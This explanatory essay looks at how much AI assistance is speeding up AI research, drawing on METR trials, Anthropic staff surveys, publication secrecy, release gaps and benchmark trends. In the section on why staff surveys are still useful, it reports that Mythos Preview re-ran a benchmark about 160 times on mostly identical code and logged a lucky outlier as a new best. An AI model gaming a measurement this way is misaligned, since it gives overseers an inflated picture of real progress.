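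The data cannot show which result is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. But according to a later estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite in their review, 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote that review, which calls their earlier result inconclusive.

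Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), say they know of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in AI research, so they use the figure for American manufacturing, about 0.7. At that value, they expect a loop in which AI improves its own software to stop before efficiency rises tenfold. Tom Davidson replies in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that labour can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than such comparisons suggest.

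The next table shows how much the elasticity matters with experiment compute held fixed and Greenblatt's starting weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute.

| Elasticity between labour and compute | R&D speedup at an uplift of 2.83 | R&D speedup at an uplift of 30 | Highest possible R&D speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (close to Whitfill and Wu's second result) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 (American manufacturing) | 1.67 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
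| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 1.77 | 6.5 | No limit |
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's first result) | 1.92 | 13 | No limit |

At an uplift of 2.83, the elasticity makes little difference unless it is zero. The AI progress speedup is 1.45 in the second row and 1.61 in the last. But at an uplift of 30, the R&D speedups differ by a factor of nearly four. People who disagree about compute bottlenecks can roughly agree about research speed in 2026 and still expect very different speeds once agents do almost all the work.

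An elasticity of exactly zero is hard to believe, because it would mean that better researchers get nothing more out of the same chips. In TasteVal, choosing experiments well could cut the chip time needed to reach a given score by more than half. A commenter on Davidson's post also argues from history that compute and labour can partly replace each other. Compute for AI experiments varied by about eight orders of magnitude over 13 years, and the labour of frontier researchers by only three or four. If neither could replace the other, most of the extra compute should have been wasted. Someone who believes in a low elasticity could answer that researchers needed the extra compute because their experiments had to grow with the models.

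That answer would be stronger if new ideas help mostly in large models, and some evidence suggests they do. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho describes a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6 times as efficient as the LSTM with a small amount of training compute, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times that amount. Some apparent research progress may therefore come from training larger models with ideas that people had years ago.

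This could change the last step of the eightfold calculation. If research by itself accounts for one-third of AI progress instead of two-thirds, an R&D speedup of 1.77 makes progress only 1.26 times as fast. Ho warns against relying too heavily on the comparison, since its experiments were tiny and applying them to modern models means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude in size. Better training data may also explain much of the progress, and agents might be able to produce such data without larger training runs.

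The calculation may also overstate the speedup by holding experiment compute fixed, because agents need chips too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not say what the share was. If it is still small, agents have taken little compute from experiments so far, but another 100-fold rise would take a large part of the chips that researchers use for experiments.

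### Could the speedup feed itself?

A speedup of 1.5 may grow, because faster research produces better models, which can then do more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this effect would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They calculate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

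They then roughly estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If uplift had risen from 1 to 4 over those 16 points, each point would have added about 9%. The 4 comes from Anthropic's staff poll, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. It is also the uplift to staff's own work rather than to research as a whole. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 4 speeds up research only 2.1 times, or about 5% per point.

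Both figures are below 15%, but they are averages over more than a year, and the gain was probably uneven. Code per person at Anthropic more than tripled between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, so the latest points may have added much more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

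## How reliable are insiders' estimates of their own speedup?

To avoid mirror imaging, outsiders can ask the people who do the work. Anthropic has asked its staff several times, and in March 2026 its researchers estimated their gain from AI at about fourfold. Staff know which tasks agents can handle, but they are much worse at judging how much faster agents make them. The few existing checks suggest that their estimates are usually too high.

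### A trial that contradicted its participants

The clearest check on these estimates is already old, since it used the AI tools of early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial of 16 experienced programmers. They worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and had contributed to them for an average of five years.

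Each programmer listed real jobs their project needed, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each job. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They noted how long each of the 246 jobs took and usually recorded their screens.

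The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut the time by 20%. The jobs actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR also asked experts in economics and machine learning for predictions, and they were even further off, expecting AI to cut the time by nearly 40%.

The programmers didn't notice the slowdown, even though they had recorded the times that showed it. Their forecasts for individual jobs correlated fairly well with how long those jobs took, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. But nobody did the same job both with and without AI, so they had to imagine how long each job would have taken the other way, and their estimates were wrong.

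The screen recordings showed that, with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the result.

We can learn very little about 2026 from the slowdown itself. The models were much weaker then, fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before, and they knew their projects so well that AI could add little to their knowledge. Their misjudgement of AI's effect may outlast the slowdown, but it is hard to apply to Anthropic's staff, because being wrong about whether a small effect helps or hurts is a smaller error than believing a job went four times as fast when it didn't.

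Correcting the fourfold estimate by the size of the error in the trial doesn't work either, because the error can be measured in two ways that give different answers, and the trial gives no reason to prefer one. The programmers thought they were 1.25 times as fast but were 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing 4 by 1.5 gives a speedup of 2.7. The error can also be measured as 39 percentage points of the original time. People who report a fourfold speedup believe their work takes 25% of the time it used to, and adding 39 points makes that 64%, which is a speedup of only 1.6.

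### Why METR could not repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By then, many programmers did not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay. METR (2026) said in February that this made the results unreliable.

Some people refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some jobs out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One didn't submit jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Another completed none of the jobs for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the rules. Programmers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long each job had taken.

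In METR's data, returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were the most likely to be missing from the data.

The refusals are also evidence of a speedup, since programmers who turn down paid work rather than do it without AI must value AI a lot. But they may value it mainly because it spares them effort. One programmer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which is more tiring as well as slower. Most programmers in the first trial kept using Cursor, even though AI had slowed the group down on average.

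METR has also tried to estimate the gain from records of what people did with AI. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that seven of METR's technical staff finished their AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have by hand. The estimate covers only tasks they gave to a coding agent, so the author treats it as a loose upper limit on the productivity gain and believes the true gain is substantially lower.

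### Speed and value

In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made their tasks 3x faster. METR also asked three questions about the value of their work, meaning what they, their team or their managers would find valuable, and the median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x. One question was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, all working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

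People's estimates of how much AI increases their speed and the value of their work can be very different and both be correct. METR gives the example of somebody who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. In a 40-hour week, the website takes four hours instead of 120. The other 36 hours of work are unaffected, so the whole week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, a speedup of 3.9x. If the website hardly matters, AI adds little to the value of the week's work. METR had expected many such cases and was surprised that the gap between people's speed and value estimates wasn't larger.

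Respondents' estimates of value may still be too high. They also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the trial that found a slowdown. They may have been right, since many of them did different work from the programmers in the trial, but those programmers had mistakenly believed in a gain of about the same size.

METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the trial and may have corrected their estimates for it, which is the explanation METR leans towards. They may also have corrected too much, or AI may help less with their work.

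METR looked more closely at seven people who had claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two others because their descriptions didn't fit its sense of what agents can do, and it had too little information to judge another two. The seventh did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The whole sample may also lean towards people with strong opinions about AI, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

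### Anthropic's staff surveys

Anthropic's surveys have been smaller and simpler than METR's, but they cover people who use its newest models in AI research.

| Survey | People asked | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2x, mean over 3x |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 staff | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 130 research staff | Median about 4x |
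| METR, AI tools in general, February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Median 3x for speed, 1.4–2x for value |

Taken at face value, Anthropic's numbers imply that the gain doubled within weeks. The writer Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this would be about sixteenfold growth per year, and is sceptical of the size of the gain. The groups also differed too much to show a trend. Answers about Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.3x to 8x, so a slightly different set of 16 people could have produced quite a different mean.

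The March poll has the largest sample. Anthropic describes it as comparing people's output with Mythos Preview to their output without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude the website in METR's example, but it doesn't exclude extra work within a project, such as a more elaborate chart that nobody needed. "Output" can also still mean quantity.

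Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than 4x, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases, and because METR's research shows that developers can overestimate the gain. The company still considers it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

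Eighteen people answered a separate survey on whether Mythos Preview could replace a junior colleague. One thought it could already stand in for an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance it could after three months of work on the software around it. Reported weaknesses included managing a vague week-long task, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its own work.

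Anthropic suspects that these numbers would also have fallen if it had discussed the question with respondents, as happened with the previous model. If a short conversation can change people's answers, some of them probably understood the question differently than Anthropic intended. "Replace" might mean only doing the tasks on a junior colleague's list, or it might also include noticing that one of the tasks is pointless.

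Anthropic later published an extended survey about Mythos Preview. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi points out an extreme gap between what staff thought the model could already do and what they thought likely within three months. Staff put the chance that it would manage vague week-long tasks by then at nearly even. Such forecasts are useful because Anthropic can check them three months later, unlike an estimate of how long last month's work would have taken without AI.

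### Greenblatt's objections

Anthropic did not explain what it meant by productivity uplift when it first announced the fourfold figure in April 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that readers also could not tell how much the company believed the number. Anthropic wrote that it took the figure seriously and that it matched the company's experience, which could be an endorsement or just politeness towards the staff. It had published almost nothing about how it ran the poll. The model was not for sale, so outsiders had hardly any other direct evidence of how much it sped up research.

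The ambiguity matters because if the figure meant a researcher uplift of 4x, Greenblatt would expect AI to fully automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four. Greenblatt thought an uplift that high was very unlikely and guessed about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone.

That guess also relies on insiders. Greenblatt talks to Anthropic employees and believes that those who have thought about the question in some detail would put the gain closer to 1.5x than to 4x. So the dispute is partly about which insiders to trust. Careful people are probably better judges, but an outsider who decides who counts as careful may choose those who agree with him. Todd reports that the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, has an estimate similar to Greenblatt's, but it adds less support if the team and Greenblatt talk to the same people.

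In a podcast interview in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave a lower figure than the staff, putting the total speedup from coding models at 15–20%. If he meant the speed of AI progress as a whole, that corresponds to a researcher uplift of between 1.45x and 1.6x under Greenblatt's formula. Staff surveyed about Opus 4.6 the same month gave a median of 2x.

Anthropic has since answered some of the criticism. It published more about the poll's method in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, and Greenblatt welcomed the extra detail. In June it added the poll's wording and the warning that 4x was probably too high, but it didn't give its own figure.

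Greenblatt's figure of 1.55 may be out of date. Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 covers a later quarter, when staff had had more time to learn to use the new models. It is also based on Anthropic's code output, so it doesn't depend on how fast people feel they are working.

### Why staff get it wrong

Staff find it harder to remember working without AI as time goes on. The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged how much difference AI made even though they were still doing some tasks by hand in the same weeks. An Anthropic employee who hasn't written code for five months has to compare today's work with a fading memory of a slower process, and the current project may never have existed without agents. Recent hires may never have done the job by hand.

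Enthusiasm also affects what people report, especially when a model is new. In the first weeks after Anthropic released Mythos Preview internally, staff claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic investigated and found that each contribution was real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic admits that it checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions nobody had noticed.

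Staff at an AI company have a particular reason to be enthusiastic about its product, because they build it and often own part of the company. This doesn't make them dishonest, but they chose the job partly because they expected AI to become very capable. They also probably remember an afternoon when an agent solved a hard problem more vividly than one when it made no progress.

Even when each person's estimate is accurate, the average can be wrong for the company as a whole. Suppose a team has three programmers and one reviewer who was already fully busy. With agents, the programmers write code four times as fast, but the reviewer works no faster. If all four answer honestly, the geometric mean of their answers, which is the type of average Anthropic reported for its poll, is 2.8x. But the team approves no more code than it used to. The programmers have no reason to notice, because the unapproved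 changes are waiting for the reviewer.

This limited view can also lead people to underestimate how much AI speeds up their work. A researcher whose training jobs stop crashing may never learn that agents fixed the system that runs them. In a survey, the researcher would count the help from their own agents but not the help that came through other teams.

### Reasons to ask anyway

Insiders' estimates are hard to dismiss because the alternatives also have problems. Trials are expensive, and METR found that people no longer want to take part in them. Standard tests have become too easy. Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks to show that a model could not yet speed up research dramatically, but Mythos Preview did so well on them that Anthropic could no longer use them for this.

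The company therefore based its judgement mainly on its experience of using the model. Its responsible scaling officer, who oversees its safety policy, talked to employees and watched how the research was going. This judgement was also an insider's estimate, and it was more cautious than the poll.

Staff also see failures that a test score would hide. Anthropic describes a case in which Mythos Preview was supposed to make a program faster. At the end, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, hoping for a lucky measurement. The typical time was about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded a stray 7.473 as a new best. An engineer who read the model's notes knew that this result was luck, but someone who saw only the final number would have counted it as progress.

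Surveys are also cheap, and a company can run one as soon as staff get a new model, months before anyone outside can try it. METR suggests asking the same people again later. If someone forecasts a gain of 2.5x for next year and then reports 2x that year, comparing the two answers can't show whether the 2x is right, but it makes careless answers harder to give.

### What a better survey would ask

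METR mainly recommends that surveys ask about value and define it carefully. It thinks respondents to Anthropic's surveys may instead have been estimating how long their current tasks would take by hand. METR's wording is an improvement but doesn't fully solve the problem, because the answers to its three value questions should have differed in a predictable order and didn't.

METR would also ask managers and people who study productivity inside the company, because they see more than one person's work and may have to decide whether spending on AI is worthwhile. Greenblatt would prefer people who understand exactly how the meanings of uplift differ, even if they aren't a representative sample. He would also like named leaders to give their own numbers. And he would like an outside organisation to run the same survey at every AI developer, because otherwise a company that words its question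 loosely will look faster than one that words it strictly.

The most demanding idea is to test what people would give up to keep AI. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. The question was hypothetical, and some people named more than their whole salary. METR suggests making the choice real by taking AI away from some respondents for a month. It also suggests asking employers, since they get most of the benefit when staff become more productive. A developer that agreed to the test would learn a good deal, but it would lose a lot of work if the staff are right. At a gain of 4x, each person who goes without AI for a month loses three-quarters of that month's output.

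## What can papers, model releases and benchmark trends tell an outsider?

When AI laboratories behaved like university groups, outsiders could follow their research closely. The laboratories published good results within months and released new models soon after training them, and test scores showed roughly how far the work had got. By 2026, the leading developers were holding back some of their papers and their strongest models, so the date of a paper or release is a poor guide to when the research happened. Benchmark scores still show that models have improved faster since 2024, but not how much of the speedup came from AI doing the research.

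### Papers

The best-documented change is at Google DeepMind, which tightened its rules on publishing, the Financial Times reported in April 2025. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of that report, some papers had to wait six months and researchers needed several approvals to publish. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company blocked other papers, including those with sensitive information about its Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad.

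An outsider who reads one of the delayed papers in October may think it describes current work, although the team had the result in April. Working methods can change a lot in that time. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents tripled between April and June 2026.

Counts of papers point the same way, though less clearly. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. They found some evidence that public output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind may have been hiding results from competitors, but it was also changing from a pure research laboratory into one that builds a product, and people who build products write fewer papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the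 share of papers with industry funding has fallen by 14% since 2020. This is weaker evidence of secrecy, because the share would also fall if everyone else published more.

The number of papers a company published was a poor measure of its progress even before this. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and counted 62 papers for Anthropic and 878 for Carnegie Mellon University between January 2020 and March 2025. That difference doesn't mean Carnegie Mellon's research moved 14 times as fast. The count also leaves out system cards.

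Companies also leave out more of the details when they do publish. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 covered in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 80 came without their training code and only four had fully open code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not disclose how long training took for several of the largest models. That information would have helped outsiders work out when the research behind a model must have ended. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted significant control over outside evaluators' publications because they were worried about trade secrets.

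The laboratories still publish on some subjects. Google DeepMind lists papers from spring 2026 on sabotage by AI systems, machine consciousness, bargaining between people and AI, and the retraining of American workers. Competitors could learn little from these about how to train a better model. Some results also come out faster than a paper would. In July 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a counterexample, found with the help of Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem. Hammersley (2026) points out in *Frontier models, transparency and trust* that the announcement was a tweet and not a preprint.

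### The missing fission papers

Outsiders have inferred secret research from a lack of publications before. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split by themselves, was serving in the Red Army. According to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, he searched foreign journals for new work on fission and found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He wrote to Stalin that the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on a bomb, and that the Soviet Union should start its own program. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* adds that the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work.

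Some of the missing papers did exist. The American Physical Society's *APS News* (2024) describes how, after the war, the journal *Physical Review* came to print papers on the discovery of plutonium.

Flyorov assumed that Western physicists would publish fission results if they were free to, as he would have. This was a kind of mirror imaging, and it worked because physicists in all these countries had shared the same habits until the war. But he could infer from the silence only that the work was secret, not how fast it was going. Germany's uranium project was small and never came close to a bomb, yet it left the same gap in the journals as the enormous American one.

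An AI company's silence is harder to interpret because it has at least three possible explanations. The company may be keeping a good result secret, it may have no result, or its staff may be too busy with the next model to write anything up. The more often companies without a breakthrough stay silent, the weaker silence is as evidence of one.

Suppose the outsider initially sees a 30% chance of a secret breakthrough and assumes that a group with one would stay silent 90% of the time. These percentages and the others below are invented.

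| Situation | Chance of silence without a breakthrough | Outsider's belief in a breakthrough after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists in peacetime, who publish almost everything | 5% | 89% |
| Physicists in wartime, many of whom have moved to other work | 30% | 56% |
| An AI company that routinely withholds results | 70% | 36% |

In the last row, silence hardly changes the outsider's view. It would be stronger evidence if a company stopped publishing on one subject while its competitors continued, but there could still be a commercial reason for that.

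Published papers can lead outsiders to underestimate or overestimate the pace of automated research. Someone who expects every good result to be published will see fewer papers and conclude that research has slowed or still moves at a human team's pace. An outsider who knows that developers keep results secret may instead take silence as a sign of a breakthrough, as Team B did with Soviet submarine detection, and credit automation with results that nobody has obtained.

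### Internal and public models

Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview before the public knew about it. The company polled them about the model in March 2026, when its best public model was still Claude Opus 4.6, and announced Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic also marks "internal access" and the later launch as separate points on its chart of code output.

That gap may have been only a few weeks, but others could be longer. In *When AI Builds AI*, the report of CSET's July 2025 workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) suggest tracking the gap between internal and public models as a sign of how automated the research has become. They reason that a company whose best model gives it a big advantage in research may want to keep that model to itself for longer. They also warn that research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems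 began to operate outside the company.

In late 2026, the gap between unreleased and public models seems to have grown mainly because of safety concerns. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. The companies were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

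There is some public evidence that unreleased models are strong. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. These proofs show what the models can do in mathematics, but not how many months ahead of the public models they are or how much they speed up AI research.

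OpenAI and Anthropic have also openly held models back. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. At the end of that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

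From outside, a pause in releases and a delay in training both look like a gap between launches. A pause in releases doesn't have to slow research, because staff may still be able to use the unreleased model. During a delay in training, even staff don't have the new model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

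### Launch dates as a clock

A company's releases can become less frequent while its research gets faster. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months, tests it for two months and releases it. Its research then becomes 1.5 times as fast, so it finishes a model every four months. But the stronger models need more testing, and the developer decides to release only every second one, so its releases are now eight months apart.

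| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time between finished models | 6 months | 4 months |
| Testing before release | 2 months | 6 months |
| Models released | All | Every second one |
| Time between releases | 6 months | 8 months |
| Largest lead of internal models over public ones | 1 generation | 3 generations |

An outsider who judges the pace of research by the launch dates would think it had slowed by a quarter. The next model released is two generations better than the last public one, and if the outsider takes this for a single step, research will seem to have doubled its speed. The developer was working at the same speed throughout, although the long wait fits the human-pace assumption and the jump fits the frictionless-automation assumption.

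Frequent launches can be just as misleading. In October 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, thought Carbon looked like a large improvement on Argon, although nobody outside Google could use it yet. The two-week gap reflects when Google chose to announce the models, since it can hardly have done all the research for Carbon in that time. Stanford HAI reports that leading models have trained for more than 100 days, so Google had either been working on both models at once or built Carbon largely from work already done for Argon.

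Companies also differ in how they divide their work into products. Stanford HAI credits OpenAI with 19 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic with 7. A developer that releases small, large and specialised versions of one system adds several models to the count from much the same research. Across the industry, the number of notable models fell slightly in 2025, while global AI computing capacity kept growing about 3.3-fold a year. An outsider counting models would have seen a slowdown, even though the count does not show whether the models themselves were improving more slowly.

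### The length of tasks

Benchmarks measure the models directly, so they avoid some of these problems. The most useful one here is METR's time horizon. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Time horizons used to double about every seven months, and more recently they have doubled about every four. That raises yearly growth from 3.3-fold to eightfold.

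The trend depends a lot on which models one compares, though. Anthropic illustrates it with three of its own. Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours a year after that. The horizon doubled about every 2.7 months between the first two and every four months between the last two. Judging by these three models alone, progress would seem to have slowed. The most likely reason is that Opus 3 was relatively weak at such tasks, so Anthropic had some catching up to do. The faster trend becomes visible only when one compares many models from several companies.

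A horizon of 12 hours also doesn't mean that a developer can hand over every 12-hour task. Todd puts the horizon of Opus 4.6 at only about one hour when the model has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time. METR's tasks are also relatively well defined. For both reasons, Todd guesses that Opus 4.6 could automate less than half of a researcher's work, which by Amdahl's law would make the researcher less than twice as productive. Outsiders make the frictionless-automation assumption if they see the horizon grow eightfold in a year and conclude that research has become eight times as fast.

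Outsiders can also underestimate progress when a benchmark becomes too easy for the best models. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers. Models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum 15 months later. After that, scores can barely rise however much the models improve, so someone who looks only at the latest results may think progress has stopped.

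Release delays can also make a trend look slower, because outsiders usually test a model only once it is public. Suppose the horizon of a company's newest internal model doubles every four months, but over one year the delay before release grows from one month to five. The company makes three doublings in 12 months, but the public sees them over 16 months, so the horizon appears to double every 5.3 months.

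Revenue is a poor measure of research speed, though Todd prefers it as a benchmark because companies can't easily game it. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) report that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. But they explain that revenue grows both from better models and from wider use of existing ones, and would probably keep growing for a while if the models stopped improving.

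### Did AI assistance make the trend steeper?

Anthropic mentions the faster trend in an essay about AI speeding up its own development. It doesn't claim that one caused the other, though a reader could easily assume so. Anthropic says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is accelerating AI development, and uses its own internal data for that instead.

AI assistance probably didn't cause the original change. Todd reports that both METR's measure and the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise faster in about 2024, and Anthropic didn't release even a preview of Claude Code until February 2025. Coding agents came too late to have started the faster trend, though they may have helped sustain it.

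More computing power is another possible cause. Steady growth in computing power can keep a trend going, but it doesn't explain why the trend got steeper unless the growth itself sped up or the new chips became more useful. The same applies to staff. The rough estimate from the commenter on Davidson's post works out at about 1.7 to 2 times as much research labour each year, which is fast, but growth was also fast before 2024.

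New training methods fit the timing better. During 2024, developers began to use reinforcement learning on a much larger scale to teach models to reason through problems, and Mills describes it as one of the techniques behind the rapid improvement. It works best when a computer can check the answer, which is often possible in software. So it may have lengthened time horizons more than it improved models' ability to do vague, open-ended research.

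These causes also overlap. One employee of an AI company told CSET's workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have made himself. His work counts as both a new training method and AI assistance, and training models in so many environments also took more computing power.

Todd looks more closely at a later jump, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview in early 2026. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, the company appeared to make six months of progress in two. Outside estimates for Epoch AI's version put Mythos roughly on the existing trend. Todd hadn't found a clear explanation for the difference, but guessed that Anthropic's version gives more weight to agentic and coding tasks. So progress may not have accelerated at all.

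If progress did speed up, Todd sees four possible reasons. The result could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after falling behind. Anthropic could have used an unusually large amount of computing power, which would fit Mythos's price, about five times that of the previous model. The models could have learned general skills, such as planning and correcting their own errors, that help with tasks of any length. Or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that the pace of progress tripled.

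Todd uses arithmetic to reject the last explanation. Greenblatt estimates an uplift of about 1.6, which Todd converts into AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. Even the fourfold gain in the staff poll would make progress less than twice as fast. Greenblatt's formula, with its usual exponent of 0.55 for labour, gives the time six months of progress would take at each level of uplift.

| Researcher uplift | AI progress speedup | Time for six months of progress |
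|---|---|---|
| 1.6x, Greenblatt's estimate as Todd gives it | 1.2x | 5 months |
| 2x, median staff answer for Opus 4.6 | 1.3x | 4.6 months |
| 4x, staff poll on Mythos Preview | 1.8x | 3.4 months |
| 12.4x, the uplift needed for the apparent jump | 3x | 2 months |

The second row is probably the most relevant, because Anthropic's staff had to build Mythos mainly with earlier models. Even if the staff were right about their gain, AI assistance would explain only a small part of the jump. The exponent is uncertain, but with 0.7 instead of 0.55, tripling the speed of progress would still take an uplift of more than 7.

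Todd finds the first two explanations most plausible but doesn't rule out the other two. A commenter on Todd's post disputes the third. If mastering tasks that last several weeks automatically let a model handle tasks that last months, the commenter argues, a junior programmer who could build a major feature alone should also be able to lead a million-line project, which companies know from experience isn't so.

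Todd proposed checking the jump against METR's measure, where Mythos should reach about 40 hours at a 50% success rate and about six hours at 80%. But the longest task in METR's set was 30 hours, and METR could say only that Mythos could work for at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Todd also suggested checking whether the next one or two major releases were above the trend, but that test is much weaker if Anthropic and OpenAI don't release their strongest models.

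## Why do experts shown the same evidence still disagree?

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. Within days, several forecasters concluded that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027. Other researchers wrote the same week that agents could not yet do open-ended research. The two groups disagree about how the work inside a laboratory happens, and most of the data so far fit more than one view. They are also partly forecasting different things, because faster research inside a company may take a long time to change anything outside it.

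METR's estimate leaves plenty of room for disagreement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other causes probably played a larger role in late 2025. But different benchmark analyses give results from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4x. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

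### Four models of automated research

The AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters at CSET's workshop often talked past one another because they had different ideas of how automation would proceed. Toner and colleagues describe four of these ideas in the workshop's January 2026 report.

In the compounding model, AI starts with a small share of the work and raises productivity by perhaps 20%. Better AI then takes on harder tasks, and the gain grows to tenfold, a hundredfold and eventually a thousandfold as people drop out of the process. This assumes that no step stays slow for long, because faster research soon produces an AI that can do that step too. The compounding model explains well how quickly Anthropic handed work over to Claude between February and August 2026.

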